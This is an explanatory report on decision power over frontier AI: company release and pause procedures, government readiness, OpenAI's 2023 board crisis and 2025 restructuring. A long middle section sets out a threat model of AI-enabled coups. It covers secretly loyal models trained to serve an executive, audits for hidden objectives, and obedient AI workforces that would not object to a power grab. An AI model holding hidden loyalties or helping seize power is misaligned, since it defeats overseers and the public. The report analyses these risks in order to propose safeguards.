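# Who Holds Decision Power over Frontier AI Development, and Whether Governments Are Ready to Take It On

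## The decisions at stake and who could make them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. In late 2026, the leading American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Chinese developers include DeepSeek.

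In each of these companies, a small number of people decide whether a model goes into training, when staff and customers may use it, and whose instructions it follows. Decision power is the ability to make such decisions, whether by formal right or in practice. The companies hold most of it. Governments already hold some through laws, contracts and testing, and some proposals would give them much more.

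The decisions arise at different stages of making a model. A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text, using a body of writing that covers nearly the entire internet. The developer then trains it further, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computer chips can run the model.

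### Why there are so few frontier developers

Most companies cannot afford to develop frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms produce them. California legislators set a roughly similar cost threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost at least $100 million in computing.

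Developers spend much of the money on specialized chips and on building or renting the data centers that house them. Few suppliers can provide either on the necessary scale. Safety work draws on the same supply of chips. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

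Specialists are scarce too. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its tests for dangerous capabilities, it offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025), more than the $400,000 salary of the president of the United States.

The size of a training run is only part of the barrier to entry. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to spending longer on a question before answering, and a far smaller version of it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan note, practically every other frontier company had replicated the approach, including DeepSeek. New methods therefore spread fast among companies that already have the chips and staff. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls, even if the cost of staying at the frontier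 does not. That is why critics of SB 1047 expected its threshold to cover quite ordinary models before long.

### Five decisions

Control over a frontier model consists of five decisions: whether to start or stop a training run, whether to use the model inside the company, whether to release it, whose instructions it follows, and who gets access to it. OpenAI's written rules are fairly detailed about who makes these decisions.

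The first decision is whether to train a model. Starting a large training run commits a great deal of money and computing power, so the chief executive and the heads of research normally make that choice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified safeguards to match. In cybersecurity, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

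In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI presented the slowdown as its own choice in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

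People much lower in the hierarchy can stop a single job. Help Net Security reported that automated monitors at OpenAI flag suspicious activity, and that the safety, security and research teams who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A central control can then cut off the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

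Anthropic also decides for itself whether to pause development. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it deems a pause appropriate, even where its safety policy does not require one. In those cases, it is also free to continue.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. It attracts less attention than release and is harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. At the internal stage, employees can connect the model to the company's code and infrastructure. The internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversee these reviews, but loosely, since OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Staff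 are in the best position to object because they see the model at work. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of the test results, with limits for highly sensitive material.

The chain of command for a release is much clearer on paper. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the final decision, which includes accepting whatever risk remains. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

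These rules date from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would revise them. But in November, Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) still described the chief executive as the final judge. It also cites a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general that gives the safety committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

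It is less clear who has the final say on a release at Anthropic. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on deployment. Staff could report violations to that officer anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of independent trustees that can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers. This gives the trustees better information but no veto over a model. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for deferring to the board on such questions.

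A developer decides whom a model obeys by writing down how the model should behave and then training it to behave that way. The company's staff do both, under the chief executive. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a "constitution". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec requires models to work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. A company may therefore have the right to decide whom its model obeys but lack the technical means to make the model comply.

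Finally, developers decide who can access a model and how much access they get. A few employees can reach the weights of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logging among the controls on this access. Outside testers may get to use a model before customers do. Customers may face identity checks or limits on use, and a developer can reserve the riskier capabilities for those it trusts. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot recall the copies afterward. Security, safety and product staff make most of these decisions, and the largest go to the chief executive.

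### People outside the chain of command

Investors, suppliers and public bodies have no formal role in the procedures just described, and most employees have no vote in them, but all of these groups can still affect the outcome.

| Who | Means of influence | Decisions most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Provide or withhold money; vote, where their shares carry votes | Training, release |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Grant, price or refuse computing capacity | Training, access |
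| Staff | Report concerns, refuse tasks, resign together | Training, internal use |
| Courts | Enforce statutes, contracts and charters when someone sues | Release, access |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Require safety plans and incident reports; set conditions on a restructuring | Release, internal use |
| Security agencies | Test models, buy them, press for terms of use | Release, obedience, access |

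Most of these means are blunt. An investor who refuses the next round of funding can leave a company short of computing power, but cannot order it to delay one particular model by a month. Testing is more precise but has little force when it happens at the developer's invitation. For example, OpenAI said that before deploying Astra, it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model's hacking ability. Government bodies that do such work include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

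Regulators act largely by requiring companies to document and report. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It commits the company to justifying in writing any risk it accepts and to reporting incidents to the authorities when the law requires it. The framework's processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model evades oversight.

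The same text shows that legal responsibility and actual decision-making can rest with different people. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, oversees these risks for European purposes. For detail on deployment decisions, however, OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides.

### Formal authority and practical ability

Suppose a company's board uses its undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive. The next morning, most of the staff say they will leave unless the chief executive returns, and the investors side with them. The board still has all its legal rights and can appoint a successor, but that person would run a company without researchers or new funding, so the directors may well conclude that they have to give way. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned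 four days later.

Formal authority is a right granted by a law, charter or contract. Practical ability is the capacity to bring about the result, and it depends on people who may refuse to cooperate. Someone can have practical ability without formal authority. An engineer on duty who halts a job overnight has more effect on it for some hours than any director, and a cloud supplier that cannot deliver chips on time can delay a training run without trying to influence it.

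A committee with the right to block a release can use that right sensibly only if it learns of problems before the release, and it usually learns of them from the executives whose decision it is supposed to check. Outsiders have even less information. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires these companies to make so little public.

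### Readiness

A government that wanted to make some of the five decisions itself would face the same gap between having the right to decide and using it. Readiness here means a government's fitness to make these decisions, and it has five parts: authority, information, expertise, willingness and restraint.

Authority is the legal right to order a company to do something, such as stop a training run or delay a release. Information means knowing about a model in time, which is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if any, will probably emerge during training, when they are also hardest to detect. A government that first examines a model shortly before release may be months late, and the company may already be using it internally.

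Expertise is the ability to judge what the information means. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favor regulating the large developers as companies over regulating individual models, say the US government has a "dearth of technical expertise". A public body hiring experts has to compete with salaries like the one OpenAI advertised. Willingness is political. Officials may leave a power unused because they fear slowing an industry they regard as a national asset, or because nobody wants to be blamed for a wrong decision.

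Restraint refers to the checks on how a government uses these powers. An official who can stop a dangerous model may also be able to demand a copy of it or a say in whom it obeys. Courts, legislatures and public scrutiny are the usual safeguards, and secrecy weakens all of them.

A shortage of one part can make the others ineffective. Officials with authority but no information end up approving the company's own account of its model, while expert testers without authority can only advise. But a lack of restraint becomes more dangerous as the other four parts improve.

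To find out who held power over a particular decision by a company or state, it helps to ask who made it, on what information, who could have overruled it, and whether anyone did. The second question matters because someone who controls what the formal decision-makers know can often determine what they decide. The third covers both who had the right to overrule the decision under a charter or statute and who could have enforced a reversal in practice. If nobody overruled the decision, those with the right to do so may have agreed with it, not known about it in time, or expected to lose.

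## How automated AI research could leave a few people in charge

OpenAI's staff had leverage when they threatened to leave in November 2023 because the company could not train or run its models without them. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors, would weaken such threats. A company would need far fewer researchers, and the few who stayed would have little to bargain with.

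In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole countries. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. The three worry most about coups by heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. The AI they describe would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking, far beyond the abilities of any system in April 2025. They argue that such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years, and that the harm from a coup would be great enough to justify preparing now. They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

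### Why rulers need other people

A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to guard the borders, collect taxes and run the factories, and any of them can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. A third official obeyed, but the refusals had turned the order into a public scandal. Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers have also often refused to join coups, and that mature democracies rarely experience coups because their soldiers stay loyal.

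AI workers would not need persuading, and there could be many of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. They divide the company's expected computing power, about 10^23 operations per second, by estimates of the brain's, which range from 10^13 to 10^17. The estimate is rough, but even one million would outnumber most countries' armed forces. A ruler with such a workforce could also discard the allies who helped him take power, which would make him harder to remove.

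### Three risk factors

Three developments would let a few people exploit this change: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

A head of state has real legal authority and good reason to want AI systems that obey blindly. Such obedience would not be the default, and courts, journalists and many developers would want a system in a ministry or an army to follow the law. But it is hard to write down when a system should refuse, because laws, instructions and ethical norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also know little about recent events, which makes it easier to fool than a human official. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some human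 engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers refuse because limits would slow the work. The company ends up with an AI workforce that will not object to a coup, even though nobody in the scenario is planning one.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary. They concede that creating one would be very difficult at present, because it takes a lot of technical work, coworkers would probably notice, and the deceptive behavior that researchers have trained into models so far is basic and easy to discover. If AI systems did the research, those coworkers would no longer be there to notice. Secretly loyal models would also be able to build the next generation with the same loyalty, so nobody would have to train it into each new model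 themselves.

Auditors' chances of finding a secret loyalty depend heavily on their access. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and others, in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. A government tester who receives only the finished model would be in the same position as that last team.

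Different groups can keep each other in check when everyone has strong AI, so exclusive access is dangerous even if governments and armies never hand their work to AI. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to fall, because development costs grow about 2.5-fold each year and because the first company to automate its research might get far ahead of the others. Fewer people may have access inside each company too. Researchers currently need the best models to do their jobs. If AI replaced them, they would lose that access, while a chief executive could demand unmonitored access. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internally deployed models could do.

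These developments reinforce each other. An executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build secret loyalties into new AI systems, and if he alone had the best AI, nobody outside the company would have the tools to find those loyalties.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to settle rules before AI can help with a coup. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or create secret loyalties. Government AI systems should not serve a party's interests. Armies should obtain AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Developers can put some of these rules into documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and others into their contracts with governments.

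To enforce the rules, independent groups would test whether models comply, and auditors with access to a model's internals, training data and code would look for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to apply even to the chief executive. Different teams would control different stages of development, so nobody could alter a model alone.

Other proposals would spread knowledge and authority more widely. Developers would tell employees, officials, auditors and legislators from all major parties what their models can do, who is using them, and with how much computing power. They would share dangerous capabilities with a few trusted bodies and give employees a say even after AI could do their jobs. Governments would avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers made it necessary.

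The people who would have to adopt these safeguards are often the ones the safeguards would restrain, such as the OpenAI executives who can decide without their Safety Advisory Group. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures and that strict rules could slow legitimate work. They answer that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. They add that no leader knows today who will end up with the best AI, so each has a reason to support limits that bind everyone. That last argument weakens with time, because executives who have pulled well ahead can guess who will have the best AI.

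### From a lead in months to a lead in capability

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company could pull ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. A gap of a few months matters little at the current pace, but if AI greatly speeds up research, the leader may make several years' worth of progress in that time. Police and armies might then be able to defend themselves against the leader's AI only by using that same AI.

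The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167, about 41 points more. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The table shows how far ahead a leader would be at that pace and at two hypothetical faster ones.

| Pace of progress | Points a year | One-month lead | Three-month lead |
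|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 15 | 1.25 points | 3.75 points |
| Twice the current pace | 30 | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Ten times the current pace | 150 | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |

At ten times the current pace, a three-month lead would cover almost the whole gap between GPT-4 and Astra. This assumes that the faster pace lasts all three months and that rivals stay exactly three months behind. The gap would be smaller if rivals could buy the leader's models and use them in their own research, and larger if the leader used its new income to buy up chips. No one knows how much political or military power a 37-point gap would bring.

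Tenfold acceleration is close to what some forecasters consider possible. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, within four months of AI research being fully automated, which is nine times the normal pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mentions economic models in which many years of progress happen within months. All of these forecasts concern a stage that no company has reached.

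Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but she thinks this would be difficult to engineer, and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in two legal requirements. A company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally. It would also have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. An outside body would have to verify both.

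The sales requirement would narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else, but it would also put a model that is good at hacking on the open market as soon as the company began using it. Davidson and colleagues would give such a model first to the people who protect critical systems. This guards against criminals better than Cotra's approach does, but less well against the company's own leaders. The requirement to obey the law avoids this choice but offers less protection against a government that can change the law.

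### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how the models rated their own work. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

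AI can therefore do much more of the work without a matching gain in speed. One reason is that people still have to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. When one step of a process gets faster, the slower steps limit the overall speed, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. Even so, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that in the scenario Anthropic thinks it is on course for, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with humans keeping control over the direction of the work. Control could become quite concentrated in such a company even without full automation.

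Experiments with programmers show smaller and less certain gains. METR (2026) reports that in an early 2025 study, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, developers from the same group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR warned that the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most may have been missing from the experiment. Surveys and company documents report speedups of 1.4 to 4 times, but these are people's own estimates, which METR has found quite unreliable.

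Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how large the gains would have to be before they fed on themselves. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. This happens when the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms

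The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given level of ability requires) to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is about 1. They put the response of AI to better algorithms at about 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency adds some seven points to the Epoch index. The remaining factor is how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, and it must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or roughly 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains engineers report that the real figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

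The product is then about 0.6, and progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding chips and people. But Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and say the 9% has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Conditions inside the companies are also changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

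Cotra's argument does not depend on the acceleration lasting forever. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work that suit it and then stalls on the rest. A spurt of a few months could put a leader well ahead of its rivals. Progress has already sped up once, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as o1.

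Outsiders have little chance of seeing such a spurt begin. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the developers. METR would like to compare the same researchers working with and without AI, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that such an experiment is hard to organize. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research. To know whether one company was about to pull ahead of its rivals, a government would have to rely on figures that the company chose to share.

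### The gap between internal and released models

Developers usually have better models than their customers do. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it in April 2025.

In 2026 OpenAI's work in mathematics occasionally showed outsiders this gap between internal and released models. In May the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Willison (2026) noted on August 1 that the ten advances came from an internal version of Astra. Customers began to get Astra about five weeks later (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

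In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with claimed solutions to hundreds of open questions, and sorted them into 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and did not say when it would release the model, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported.

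A computer can check many of the proofs, but OpenAI accepts that some of the others may contain errors. The independent mathematicians it consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but neither the prompts nor the model's name, and the mathematicians have not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

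The manuscripts suggest a considerable gap but don't measure it, which would require testing a released model on the same 4,000 problems. AI could also improve much faster in mathematics than in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Political strategy and persuasion, which would matter more in a coup, are much harder to check. But many problems in AI research have answers that a computer can test, so a company could gain a large lead in research before its models were especially good at politics.

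### Objections and replies

AI companies may stay close to their rivals. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics, according to Axios. In one dataset on the most expensive models, Davidson and colleagues count four groups that trained them between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since. Cotra replies that companies can remain only months apart and still grow far apart in capability. Competition between companies also does little to stop power from concentrating within each of them. So far, though, automation has not shrunk the workforce at frontier developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025, so there were still enough employees to make a threat to resign effective.

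Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are another source of competition. DeepSeek's open R1 model came out only four months after OpenAI's o1. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that less wealthy groups can often match a frontier model within one to two years, because the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year. But imitators need a published method to follow or a released model to learn from, and a company that keeps its best system to itself provides neither. If research sped up, a delay of even a few months would also leave them much further behind than it does today.

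Companies also depend on states. Data centers need permits and electricity, governments can restrict the supply of advanced chips, and companies need courts and police to enforce their property rights. Davidson and colleagues answer that the usual legal remedies are slow. Antitrust cases often take many years, US law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anticompetitively, and executives can lobby for delay. A government could act faster by cutting off a company's electricity, but only if its officials knew in time what was happening and did not already rely on the company's AI for their own security.

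For now, this dependence makes a coup by a chief executive the less likely danger. It doesn't protect against one by a head of state, who already commands the police. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering a state, and that nationalization would also risk concentrating power.

Force also requires physical means. Software cannot arrest anyone, and human soldiers still carry most of the weapons. Davidson and colleagues accept that building robots able to match people at every task would take significant technical progress, but they expect competition between armies to speed up automation. A leader might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

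A leader can also take over a state without a military coup, by dismantling the checks on his office. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labor, a leader could apply the law selectively against opponents, watch far more of the population, and replace the officials who might have refused to take part. Replacing them would require much less new technology than building an army of robots, since most of them do desk work.

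## OpenAI's board, from the 2023 dismissal to the 2025 restructuring

The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is still the clearest test of whether a board can overrule the head of a frontier developer. OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss him but could not keep him out. A restructuring in October 2025 gave OpenAI's nonprofit board new written powers over the business, but most of its members also sit on the business's own board.

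### What the board could do in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

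The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could hire or dismiss the chief executive. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, so they could lawfully make decisions that cost investors money, and the nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote them out. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but had no seat on the board.

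The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

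Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

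Late on Tuesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Why the directors lost

The staff's leverage was their threat to leave, which was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, already supplied OpenAI's computing, and held rights to much of its technology. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. The investors might well have lost, but OpenAI would still have needed their money for its next models.

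The board also said very little about its reasons. Toner said in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. Secrecy allowed them to complete the vote, but afterward the staff had to choose between a popular leader and an unexplained decision.

Toner also gave the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. She said he had withheld information for years and sometimes lied to the board, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

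OpenAI bases its account on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company summarized in March 2024 without publishing a full report. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and Stokel-Walker notes that they did not find that concerns about AI safety had prompted it. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the board had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board that month. When Toner spoke out, Taylor replied that she was revisiting matters the review had settled, and that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

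The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can distrust what its chief executive says about safety even if no particular model has alarmed it. If Toner is right, the directors had lacked reliable information long before they lost support. The staff and investors who reversed the decision had heard even less about the reasons for it.

### From a conversion to a compromise

The dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science.

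That plan could go ahead only if two state officials did not object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, conducted his own review. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring closed on October 28.

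Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, compares the three arrangements.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Rights of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two, at best | Mission comes first for safety and security only |
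| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and Altman reportedly took no equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

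Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft has no say in choosing OpenAI's directors, but it remains a supplier that OpenAI would struggle to replace quickly.

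The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. OpenAI points to the warrant, which gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so it would have to be worth more than roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed and could bias its safety committee when a slower release would serve the public better.

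### Shares that carry control

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation would keep this right even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue more Class N shares, as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Except in some acquisitions, it also needs that approval to create other shares with a vote in electing directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, but it must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to the loss of its right to appoint directors. The notice gives him time to go to court, though he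 has no veto under the memorandum.

The Foundation's right to dismiss directors is weaker than its right to appoint them, because it shares the right to dismiss with the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director, although the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The other shareholders held 74% of the equity at closing. If votes are proportional to equity, holders of about nine-tenths of their shares would have to agree to remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

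The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore matter for control. If it sold them, it would keep the right to appoint directors, but the new owners could join other shareholders in voting those directors out.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month Sutskever and Jan Leike, another leading safety researcher, left the company. Leike said that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) observed that his role could attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and the board gave it wider powers under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

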